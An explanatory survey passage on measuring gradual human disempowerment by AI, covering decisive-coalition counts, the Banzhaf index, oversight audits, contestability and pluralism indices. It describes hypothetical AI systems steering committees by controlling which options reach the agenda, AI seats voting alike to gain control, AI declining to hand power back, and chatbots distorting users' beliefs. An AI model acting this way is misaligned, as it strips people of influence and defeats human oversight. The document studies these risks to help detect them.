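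Their first example shows that a group can pursue a goal that none of its members has. It is actor-critic, a common design for learning software in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will earn. The actor aims for high predictions and the critic aims for accurate ones. Neither aims for the reward itself, but the researchers prove that together they behave like one agent that does.

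They also simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution, up to a point, and suffer from the world total. The researchers changed how much individual citizens gained, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by giving each country a single utility function:

$$U_c = A_c q_c - B_c q_c^2 - D_c Q^2$$

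Here q_c is the country's pollution, Q is the world total, and the other letters set how much the country gains and suffers. A neural network learned how changes in citizens' preferences alter the country's. The table compares its errors, added up over the five countries, with the errors from assuming that pollution stays the same:

| Voting rule | How it works | Error, country as one agent | Error, assuming no change |
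|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | Citizens report what each level is worth to them and pay for the costs they impose on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median | Everyone names a level and the middle one wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | One citizen, picked at random, sets the level | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Countries that use either of the first two rules behave a lot like single agents. Under the random dictator, the model does worse than assuming that nothing changes.

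This test doesn't rank the rules by how much say they give people. A country with a permanent dictator would pass perfectly, because the dictator's utility function has exactly the form the model assumes. The random-dictator rule fails, although it gives every citizen the same chance of deciding. Coherent behaviour doesn't require shared control. A city run by the planning system, for example, could be a very coherent agent with the goal of cheap road repairs.

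The link between citizens' preferences and their country's goal is more useful for measuring influence. For example, if a city's residents changed their preferences but the goal that best explains the city's behaviour stayed the same, they would have lost influence over it. A measure of this link would pass the detection test, but it requires changing everyone's preferences, which researchers can do only in a simulation.

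### RAND's model of decisive coalitions

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), who work at the American policy research organisation RAND, propose to track decision-making power more directly. Their model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual choices into collective ones. It describes decisions in terms of decisive coalitions, sets of decision-makers whose agreement is enough to fix the outcome. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being decisive.

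Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. They also describe three ways AI can reduce human agency. Institutions can remove people from decision-making roles (human disenfranchisement), give AI systems decision-making power (AI enfranchisement), or let AI systems shape which alternatives reach the people who decide (AI agenda control).

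Suppose the city gives its street plans to a committee of five that decides by majority. Any three members can pass a plan, and there are ten ways to choose three members from five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions. The city then replaces the human members with AI systems, one at a time:

| AI seats | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
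| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When AI members hold two of the five seats, the three humans can still pass any plan they agree on. If AI members gain a third seat, the two remaining humans can't pass anything without an AI vote, and the AI members can pass plans without them. This third seat matters most, but it removes only one all-human coalition, while the first AI seat, which is the least dangerous, removes six. Monitoring only the number of all-human coalitions would therefore give a misleading picture of the danger.

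The minimal coalitions keep three members each as the city gives seats to AI, but they shrink if the city abolishes seats instead. A committee of three humans has three minimal coalitions of two members each, and a single official has one coalition of one. In both cases every coalition is still entirely human, so the composition metric does not change even though fewer people decide.

The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. The city reaches it when the planning system replaces the committee. But a committee of five humans that requires unanimity also has only one minimal coalition, all five members, which is decisive for every plan. A human dictator is also a single minimal coalition that decides everything. The number of coalitions therefore means little without their size and composition.

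In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains why people might be unable to regain power once AI systems hold it. The systems would have to agree to give it back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex.

A count of seats doesn't capture any of these obstacles. Sienicki and Sienicki use separate quantities for how much effective influence people have at a given time and the chance that they keep or regain it. A committee with three AI seats scores low on the first, but could score high on the second if residents can vote the AI members out next spring and still know how to plan streets.

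### What the coalition count detects

Measuring the composition of coalitions can pass the detection test where measuring responsiveness fails. Suppose the city gives three seats to AI systems that happen to like the same streets as residents. Opinions, chatbot answers and street plans all stay the same, so responsiveness, measured as the slope between opinion and policy, does too. But once the AI systems take their seats, no all-human coalition can decide the outcome.

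The count can also give false alarms. If an AI member must vote as residents instruct it, and they can replace it when it doesn't, they may have more influence through that seat than through a human councillor who ignores them. The count would still record the loss of a human seat.

A more serious problem for the gradual disempowerment hypothesis is that humans who hold seats may not represent the public. The city's council could consist of five humans who have stopped listening to residents because data centres pay for everything. All ten minimal coalitions would be human, but the residents would still have lost their influence. If power is more likely to end up with a small human elite than with AI, as Tom Davidson argues, counting humans will miss this more important loss. It would be better to classify seats by who can remove their occupants, and to include elections as an earlier stage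 of the decision.

### The Banzhaf index

An older measure, the Banzhaf index, extends the decisiveness calculation for the three-person committee to any voting rule, treating every combination of the other members' votes as equally likely. For member i of a group of n,

$$\beta_i = \frac{\text{combinations of the others' votes in which } i \text{ decides the result}}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

On the five-seat committee, a member is decisive when the other four split two against two. That happens in 6 of 16 combinations, so each member's index is 0.375. It stays at 0.375 however many seats go to AI, because the formula doesn't depend on whether members are human. The humans' share of the total falls by 20 percentage points with each seat they lose, including the third, which gives AI a majority.

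The picture changes if the AI members vote alike. The city might buy all of them from the same company, in which case their votes would be anything but independent. Treating them as one voter with several votes gives these results:

| AI seats | Each human's index if AI members vote independently | Each human's index if AI members always vote alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
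| 2 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0 |

If two AI members always vote alike, the pair has a Banzhaf index of 0.75, three times that of any human. If three do, the humans' votes never affect the outcome. The index can therefore show this loss of human influence, but only if researchers know how closely the AI members' votes agree.

To find out whether models vote differently, an institution could give them the same plans and compare their votes before it assigns any seats. Output diversity scores can't replace this test, because two models can describe time with the same metaphor and still vote differently on a parking scheme.

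Counting coalitions shows what the humans could decide if they voted together, while the Banzhaf index shows how often one person's vote would change the outcome if everyone voted independently.

### Choosing the options

An AI system without a vote can control what a committee decides by choosing its options. Suppose all five members are human and have these preferences:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
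|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Expand broadly | Expand with exemptions | Keep current access |
| One | Expand with exemptions | Expand broadly | Keep current access |
| Two | Keep current access | Expand with exemptions | Expand broadly |

Expansion with exemptions would beat either alternative by three votes to two, but an AI system prepares the meeting and chooses which two options go on the agenda. If it offers only broad expansion and current access, broad expansion wins. It can get current access through by pairing it with something everyone dislikes, such as closing the streets to ambulances. The system can therefore obtain any of the three results, although every member votes freely.

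All ten minimal coalitions still consist only of humans, every human's Banzhaf index is still 0.375, and the system's is 0. A seat count does not measure this loss because it is calculated as if members could vote for any option.

A better count would include only coalitions that can both put an option on the agenda and pass it. If only the AI system can propose exemptions, any coalition that can bring one about must include the system and three humans, so no all-human coalition qualifies. If any member can add an option during the meeting, all ten human coalitions are decisive again, at least for options that somebody thinks of.

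That last condition may fail in practice. Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people wouldn't know about the options AI had left out. This is one case where a coverage score could provide evidence about power. Researchers could collect residents' proposals independently and check how many appear in the system's shortlists. The researchers would also need to know why the system dropped a proposal, since there might be a good reason, such as cost.

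### Human approval and real oversight

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes areas such as military decisions and critical infrastructure. The city could require at least one human vote for every plan on the committee with three AI seats, so that the AI members could not pass a plan alone. But if one of the two humans approves whatever the AI members propose, the AI members can still pass any plan they propose.

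RAND suggests looking at how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system controls. Boudreaux puts more weight on trends than on any single figure, because thousands of individually reasonable decisions to delegate can leave nobody in charge.

Override rates are hard to interpret. People might accept 98% of a system's recommendations because the system is very good, or because they have stopped reading them. A post called *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests testing for such "rubber-stamping" by sending overseers examples that they should flag. This test could distinguish between two planning offices that both override 2% of recommendations. If a tester slips 100 obviously bad plans into each office's queue, and one office stops 90 of them while the other stops 5, then only the first office is really checking.

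One reply to the post adds that this kind of test mostly catches failures the tester already expects. It can also miss institutional problems, such as an official who recognises a bad plan but lets it through for fear of liability, or one who raises the alarm and waits months for a response.

### Broader indicators

Most decisions aren't made by a committee with numbered seats, so some researchers propose indicators for whole sectors. In the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Their cultural indicators include the share of popular content that AI produces and how common close relationships between people and AI are. In politics, they add the role of AI in courts and security services to the indicators of legislation and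 policymaking described earlier.

These figures could be useful early warnings because they track how much institutions still depend on people. But they don't measure whether people lose influence when that dependence falls. Pensioners, for example, earn no wages but often have a lot of political influence.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects to many proposals that use AI use as a measure, because heavy use doesn't necessarily mean a loss of control. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they may simply be getting more done. An artist who uses a tool to realise a particular vision has more control than one who picks from whatever it generates, although both would count as AI users. The post recommends adding interviews and other social science research to find out what people are doing with AI. It also suggests asking whether people feel disempowered and whether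 they can predict how a system will behave.

The proposed AI Power Disparity Index would combine many such indicators to describe how much power the technology sector, governments, academia and civil society have over one another. It would cover the resources each group can use, the behaviour it can change, and what it must give up to do so. Experts would settle the details over several rounds of surveys and discussion. So far the index is a framework and contains no measurements.

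The index would probably be best at showing power moving from governments to technology companies. It would be less helpful for tracking the power of the city's residents, because it puts the general public and campaign groups in the same category. It could therefore miss a well-funded campaign group gaining influence while ordinary residents lost theirs. The index also tracks the power of human groups, not algorithms, so a planning system that nobody really directs would appear only as part of the power of the council or the system's supplier.

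### Harm to individual users

The largest body of direct evidence concerns individuals. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for three ways a conversation might disempower a user. The assistant might distort the user's view of reality, the user might leave value judgments to the assistant, or the assistant might take over actions that ought to express the user's values.

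The researchers used one Claude model to screen out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one to rate the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone values, most ratings measure the potential for disempowerment. The researchers looked separately for signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user regretting a message the assistant had written.

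| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had acted on distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken actions against their values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, software development | below 1% |

The figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. Conversations with severe potential to distort a user's view of reality are rare, but the researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily.

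In separate data, users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more positively than average. Self-reports therefore seem less reliable as a warning, because people may enjoy the conversations that disempower them.

The total number of these cases doesn't measure the loss of collective influence, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose chatbots mislead 2% of a city's voters about expanding car-free streets. If they push half of these voters each way, the result doesn't change. If they push all of them from support to opposition, a 51 to 49 majority for expansion becomes a 49 to 51 minority, even though the rate of individual harm is still 2%.

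The measure also fails the detection test, because *Who's in Charge?* explicitly distinguishes it from whether the world matches a person's values. It would count residents as empowered if they understood the street plans and wrote honest letters to the council, even if nobody opened the letters.

Conversely, many people might take bad advice about their relationships while their city government still follows its voters. The researchers describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than what they measured. They suggest the two could be connected through work, if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone but produce things that reflect human values less well. Testing that would require data on what the teams produce and who adopts it, as well as on their conversations.

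### Data that institutions would have to release

Boudreaux says that RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making. An audit of the city's street planning would need records that institutions don't usually publish together:

| Records | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Voting rules, seats, who can remove each member, and which model is behind each AI seat | Find the decisive coalitions and any AI members likely to vote alike |
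| All options considered, with who added or dropped each one and why | Detect agenda control |
| AI recommendations, final decisions and the time spent on each | Track overrides and hurried approvals |
| Results of tests with deliberately bad recommendations | Check whether human members would intervene |
| Results of exercises without the AI system | Check whether people could take the work back |

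Councils often publish their rules and votes, so anyone could already calculate which coalitions can decide an outcome. A record of how the options were narrowed down is harder to get. If a supplier's software discards most plans before an official sees them, the council may not have that record and would have to require the supplier to keep one.

A company won't want to publish every deal it considered, and a military won't reveal its options, but either could let an independent auditor inspect the records and publish only summary figures, such as how many decisions a coalition of humans alone could have made and how often humans added an option. The auditor would also have to choose the test cases and keep their timing secret, because officials who know a test is coming will read more carefully than usual.

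## Measuring whether people can challenge and change decisions

Contestability is the ability of affected people to challenge a decision, or the rule behind it, and get it changed. Most residents will never sit on the committee that plans their streets, but they can object to its decisions. Counting the coalitions on the committee reveals little about what those residents can do themselves.

Pettit treats this ability as central to democracy. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people don't need to have approved every public decision to be free under it, but they do need to be able to contest those decisions effectively. For that, decisions must rest on reasons people can dispute, and people need a channel for disputing them and a forum that gives objections a proper hearing. In the city, the 20% who want to keep current access may lose the vote and still share in control over the council,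 provided the council has to answer their objections and change the plan when the objections are right.

### Five parts of a challenge

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 public submissions on a proposed Australian framework for AI ethics. The submissions broadly treated contestability as a protection for individuals, but left open who could use it and how. Dividing the ability to contest decisions into five parts helps in measuring it.

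Suppose the city's planning system also decides which drivers may enter car-free streets, and it refuses a permit to a woman who drives her disabled father to appointments.

| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Who may challenge | Only the woman | Also carers' groups and people the rule will affect later |
| On what grounds | Errors in her application | Also the rule, the data and the system's objective |
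| At what cost | A fee, a lawyer and months of waiting | Free, quick and with help available |
| Before whom | The office that refused her | An independent tribunal or ombudsperson |
| With what power | It can ask the office to think again | It can grant the permit and order a new rule |

Adding these parts into one score would be a mistake, because a failure in one can make the others useless. If the tribunal is independent, free and open to everyone but has no power to change anything, the city would score 80% even though the process couldn't get the woman her permit.

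Many researchers hope that explanations will help people challenge decisions. A counterfactual explanation, for example, might tell the woman that she would have received a permit if she had lived two streets closer. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that such explanations usually amount to recourse, which treats the decision as correct and tells people how to get a different one. Contestability, by contrast, starts from the possibility that the decision is wrong.

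They show that standard explanations, even combined with common sense, reveal only that a model makes errors somewhere among cases like the person's. The woman would have better grounds for getting the decision reversed with evidence that the system recorded her address incorrectly, that it left out a decisive fact such as a doctor's letter, or that other equally accurate models disagree about her case.

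Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately judge decision-makers by the decision-makers' own standards, so none of this evidence would help someone who thinks those standards are wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability more narrowly still, as giving a person information they can use to demand a reversal. By that definition, the decision could be fully contestable even if nobody were obliged to hear the woman. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) proposes letting people demand justifications as well as factual explanations. The council would then have to defend its view that cheap road repairs matter more than her father's appointments.

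### A decision, a rule and an objective

People can win every appeal against individual decisions without changing the system that makes those decisions. Lyons and colleagues describe how this happened in Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which for four years compared welfare payments with tax returns and automatically demanded repayment from people it flagged as overpaid. When some people appealed, a tribunal overturned their debts and identified faults in the whole scheme. The government kept using it anyway, and many people never contested their debts. The government conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to refund payments only after a class action.

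*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things a person can challenge. In its example, a bank's model refuses loans to people who have taken career breaks. An applicant can object to the refusal, to the way the model treated her parental leave, or to the rule applied to everybody. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) calls a system globally contestable if a challenge to one case can persist and improve later decisions about others. In the planning system, the objective of cheap repairs is a further target above the rules, because somebody chose it.

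People often need to act as a group to challenge rules and objectives. A single refused permit looks much the same whether the system made a mistake or discriminates against carers, and the difference may be visible only across hundreds of cases. Groups can also share the cost of a lawsuit.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how such challenges go, tracing 43 disputes over AI systems. Institutions commonly denied responsibility, played down the harm, cited trade secrecy to avoid disclosure or made small concessions. In Arkansas, officials adjusted care for individual plaintiffs but resisted changing the algorithm that had cut many disabled people's care.

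Idaho claimed that its formula for Medicaid budgets was a trade secret. Plaintiffs argued that the state had denied them any meaningful chance to contest cuts to their budgets, and in 2017 they won a court order to replace the formula. Idaho had still not fully complied with the order fourteen years into the dispute.

Other challenges succeeded within a year. For example, British students forced the government to withdraw an exam-grading algorithm in 2020, when the harm was obvious, its source was clear and an alternative was available. Challenges did worse when the harm had not yet happened and the demand threatened an institution's central interests, as with employees' protests against Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government.

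Gradual disempowerment would probably be one of the hardest things to contest, because its harms are spread across many institutions, each with good reasons to keep its AI systems. But Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, mostly high-profile disputes, so we can't infer from their cases how often challenges succeed.

More power to challenge decisions isn't always better. If any resident could halt any street plan, people with spare time and good lawyers could block every plan, and the city would lose much of its ability to act. A measure should therefore record how many challenges succeed, who brings them, and who wins them.

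### From 634 concepts to six criteria

Mushkani distinguishes outcome pluralism, which is pluralism in a system's outputs, from procedural pluralism, which is pluralism in authority, including authority over the system's categories, evidence, evaluation and revision. Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism are all forms of outcome pluralism in this sense.

One of Mushkani's cases concerns a model that generates images of public spaces. Over two years, a project with 30 community organisations collected 634 concepts of what makes such spaces inclusive. Workshops consolidated these into six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Participants then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images on these criteria. For training, the researchers used majority votes to label one image in each pair as preferred and the other as rejected.

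The trained model's images won more comparisons than the original model's, although many comparisons remained neutral. Mushkani accepts that the training worked in this respect. The concern is that a label that names a winner can't record why a rater was neutral. The image might not show enough to judge, two good features might balance out, or the rater might see no difference.

No model could use 634 concepts without some simplification, and the communities helped choose the six criteria. Mushkani considers simplification acceptable if its scope is limited, the reasons and the dissent stay on record, and people can appeal or revise it. The researchers could have trained on each criterion separately and reported how often people were neutral. It remains unclear whether the communities could later revise the criteria or stop the model from being used in ways they disliked.

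Mushkani proposes an audit that marks people's powers to challenge and change decisions as documented, partially documented, absent or unknown. It distinguishes between consultation, a right of appeal and a right of veto, so holding a workshop doesn't count as giving people authority. Nobody has yet shown that different auditors would reach the same verdicts or that the audit improves decisions. The evidence for the case comes from Mushkani's own related work.

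### The AI Pluralism Index

Mushkani (2025) earlier tried to measure this kind of pluralism in *Measuring What Matters*. The paper's AI Pluralism Index rates AI developers on four equally weighted pillars: participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability. Raters score each indicator from 0 to 1 using public documents, such as minutes of advisory bodies, independent audits and appeal procedures.

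They can't find evidence for most indicators, so the treatment of gaps matters a great deal. The index has three versions. One averages only the indicators with evidence, one counts every unknown as 0, and one counts every unknown as 1. If s is the average over known indicators and C is the coverage, meaning the share of indicators with evidence, then for each pillar

$$\text{lowest score} = C s \qquad \text{highest score} = C s + (1 - C)$$

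The main pilot results, from evidence collected up to September 2025, use the known-only version. Applying the formulas to the overall figures gives a rough range for each company (the range would be exact if coverage were the same in every pillar):

| Company | Known-only score | Coverage | Approximate lowest | Approximate highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.32 | about 40% | 0.13 | 0.73 |
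| Anthropic | 0.20 | about 28% | 0.06 | 0.78 |

OpenAI leads on the known-only and lowest scores, but Anthropic leads on the highest because more of its evidence is missing. The pilot therefore can't establish which company gives people more say. Mushkani recommends that buyers use the lowest score, which is sensible because it gives companies a reason to publish evidence. The scoring also doesn't clearly separate a zero from an unknown, since the general scoring guide gives 0 when raters find no verifiable document.

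Mushkani acknowledges that the index can miss good practices that a company keeps private, that it favours developers with documents in English, and that companies could game it by publishing procedures they don't follow. Requiring dated documents and giving credit for outside audits makes such gaming harder.

A company could also score well by following its procedures honestly without conceding anything. For participation, the index gives credit for completing a cycle of input, deliberation and decision, and rejecting a proposal with reasons completes the cycle. Suppose two companies each publish their responses to 100 public proposals. One adopts 40, and the other rejects them all with reasons. Both could earn full marks for that consultation. Researchers could use the published responses to calculate the share of proposals adopted, which would be more informative than the mark.

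### Whether public input binds

*Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates choices about values from choices about who may make them. Deciding to train a chatbot on a survey of residents is a choice about values, and it leaves open whether the developer was entitled to choose the survey, the sample and the voting rule. Kasirzadeh also warns of "pluralistic value-washing", where a little visible diversity hides an approach that still serves one set of values.

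The COMAL framework, from *Value pluralism and AI value alignment*, turns this into five headings: criteria, origin, measurement, aggregation and legitimacy. For the city's chatbot, these cover what counts as a value, whose values count, how developers record those values, how developers combine them, and what entitles anyone to make those choices. The framework is a good checklist for finding decisions people might want to contest, but it doesn't establish whether contesting them would work.

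Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, address power more directly. Their Democracy Levels rank how much authority an organisation has handed to a democratic process. Applied to the city's street plans, they look like this:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The council decides alone |
| 1 | A residents' assembly advises the council when the council asks |
| 2 | The assembly writes a plan, which takes effect unless the council amends or vetoes it under a procedure set in advance |
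| 3 | The assembly's plan is binding if it is feasible and within its remit |
| 4 | A binding assembly starts automatically, for example when 5,000 residents sign a petition |
| 5 | Residents' institutions also decide when and how such assemblies take place |

Level 4 matters most for contestability. A council at level 3 has to obey an assembly but can avoid being bound by never calling one. At level 4, residents can start the process themselves if they control what triggers it.

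The levels also show how an organisation can give up power over individual cases while keeping power over the rules. Ovadya and colleagues place the binding decisions that Meta's Oversight Board makes about individual posts at level 4, but its policy advice only at level 1. A user can therefore get a post restored while the rule it was removed under stays in force. The board also wasn't designed to represent the public.

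Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model. Ovadya and colleagues put the project at level 1 because Anthropic could decide what to do with the results. Peter and Devlin (2025) report in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that Anthropic adopted only one of the publicly voted principles in its later models. OpenAI's exercise with the Model Spec would also be at level 1, since the company chose which proposals to accept.

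The level means little without the scope of the decision, since a binding vote on the colour of a city's benches ranks above serious advice on its whole transport plan. Ovadya and colleagues also warn that binding an organisation to a badly informed or unrepresentative process can be risky, and they provide a separate set of questions for assessing the quality of the process.

### Legal rights in the European Union

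Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can make such a decision only if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

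Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't specify how a review should work, and official guidance suggests that the organisation can review its own decision. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already entitles people to the three kinds of evidence they recommend. A decision can fall outside Article 22 if a human is involved, although the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *SCHUFA* case (2023) that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

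The law may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of a package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a way to cut business costs. Member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and the EU institutions will negotiate next (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The existing Article 22 applies until they produce a new law.

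Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that organisations base on certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person has the final word. Someone who suffers a significant adverse effect can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but has no right under Article 86 to have the decision changed. The Act originally set Article 86's start date as 2 August 2026, but *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the EU approved amendments that June. Because the right to an explanation depends on the Act's high-risk category, any delay to the rules for that category makes it less certain when people can rely on it.

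The woman who needs a permit might be able to use one or both of these rights. Residents who object to the street plan probably can't use either, because the plan isn't a decision about any one of them. Article 86 also excludes the Act's critical infrastructure category, which includes safety systems for road traffic. The residents would have to use planning law, the courts or an election. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) adds non-judicial channels such as mediation and ombudspersons, which may be cheaper.

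### Counting what challenges achieve

Measuring what happens when people object requires records of their challenges, because rights and procedures only describe what should happen. Three simple statistics would be a good start, though each can mislead: the time to a decision, the reversal rate, and the share of challenges that change a rule.

Researchers should measure the time from a challenge until something changes in practice. In Idaho, measuring only up to the 2017 court order would have missed the years of delay that followed. Researchers also need to count unresolved cases, or an institution could improve its average by settling easy complaints and leaving hard ones open.

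The reversal rate is the share of challenged decisions that a reviewer overturns. Suppose the planning system refuses 1,000 permits in a year, 50 drivers appeal and 30 win. The reversal rate is 60%, which looks responsive. Independent reviewers then check a random sample of all the refusals and find that 20% were wrong, or about 200 in total. Even if all 30 reversals corrected real errors, the more useful figure is much lower:

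$$\text{correction rate} = \frac{\text{wrong decisions reversed}}{\text{all wrong decisions}} = \frac{30}{200} = 15\%$$

A low reversal rate is just as ambiguous. The original decisions may have been good, or the reviewers may approve almost anything.

Researchers could have exposed the problem with robodebt by measuring the share of challenges that change a rule, because some individuals won but the scheme continued. But if 20 of the 50 drivers object to the same rule and the city abolishes it after the first appeal, as few as 2% of challenges could count as changing a rule, even though the change helped all 20 drivers and everyone after them. Researchers would do better to count the distinct rules that people challenge, the share of those rules that change, and the number of people each change affects. They should then check that later decisions follow the new rule.

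The 950 drivers who didn't appeal may have accepted the refusal, or they may not have known they could appeal, lacked the money, or expected to lose. Lyons and colleagues cite Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, in which many of the 230 who had appealed against moderation decisions struggled with the process. Some couldn't find instructions, and others never got a reply. People who have had that experience may not appeal again, so the number of appeals could fall without anyone becoming more satisfied.

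The city could interview drivers who didn't appeal to find out why. It could also waive the fee and offer help to a random half of the drivers it refuses. If 15% of that half appeal and 5% of the others do, cost and difficulty were holding people back. If the rates are the same, drivers might be satisfied or might think appealing is pointless, and the city would need the interviews to find out which.

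### Can these measures detect a loss?

Suppose an appeals panel can send street plans back to be redone. Residents could lose this protection if the council openly abolished the panel's power, or if it left the power in place but stopped carrying out the panel's orders, perhaps because nobody could redo a plan without the planning system. In both cases, residents' opinions, the chatbot's answers and the current street plan would stay the same.

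| Measure | Council abolishes the power | Council ignores the panel's orders |
|---|---|---|
| AI Pluralism Index | No change | No change |
| Rights under Articles 22 and 86 | No change | No change |
| Record of the panel's formal powers | Changes | No change |
| Reversal rate | Falls, if people still appeal | No change, since the panel still rules for them |
| Time until a change in practice | Rises, if people still appeal | Rises, if people still appeal |

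The index doesn't measure either loss because it rates AI developers, not councils. Even an index of councils would miss the second loss if it were based on published procedures. The Democracy Levels would register a formal withdrawal of power from a residents' assembly, but they could also miss a council's quiet refusal to obey the assembly unless assessors checked whether the council kept its commitments.

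Tracking challenges through to their results is the only approach in the table that can detect both losses, but it can't be used when nobody files a challenge. Residents who like the current plan may not file any for years. Auditors could file test challenges instead, such as a well-founded objection to a minor parking rule, and check whether anything changes on the street. They would also have to test objections to more important rules, because a council that readily moves a parking bay may still refuse to reconsider the planning system's objective.
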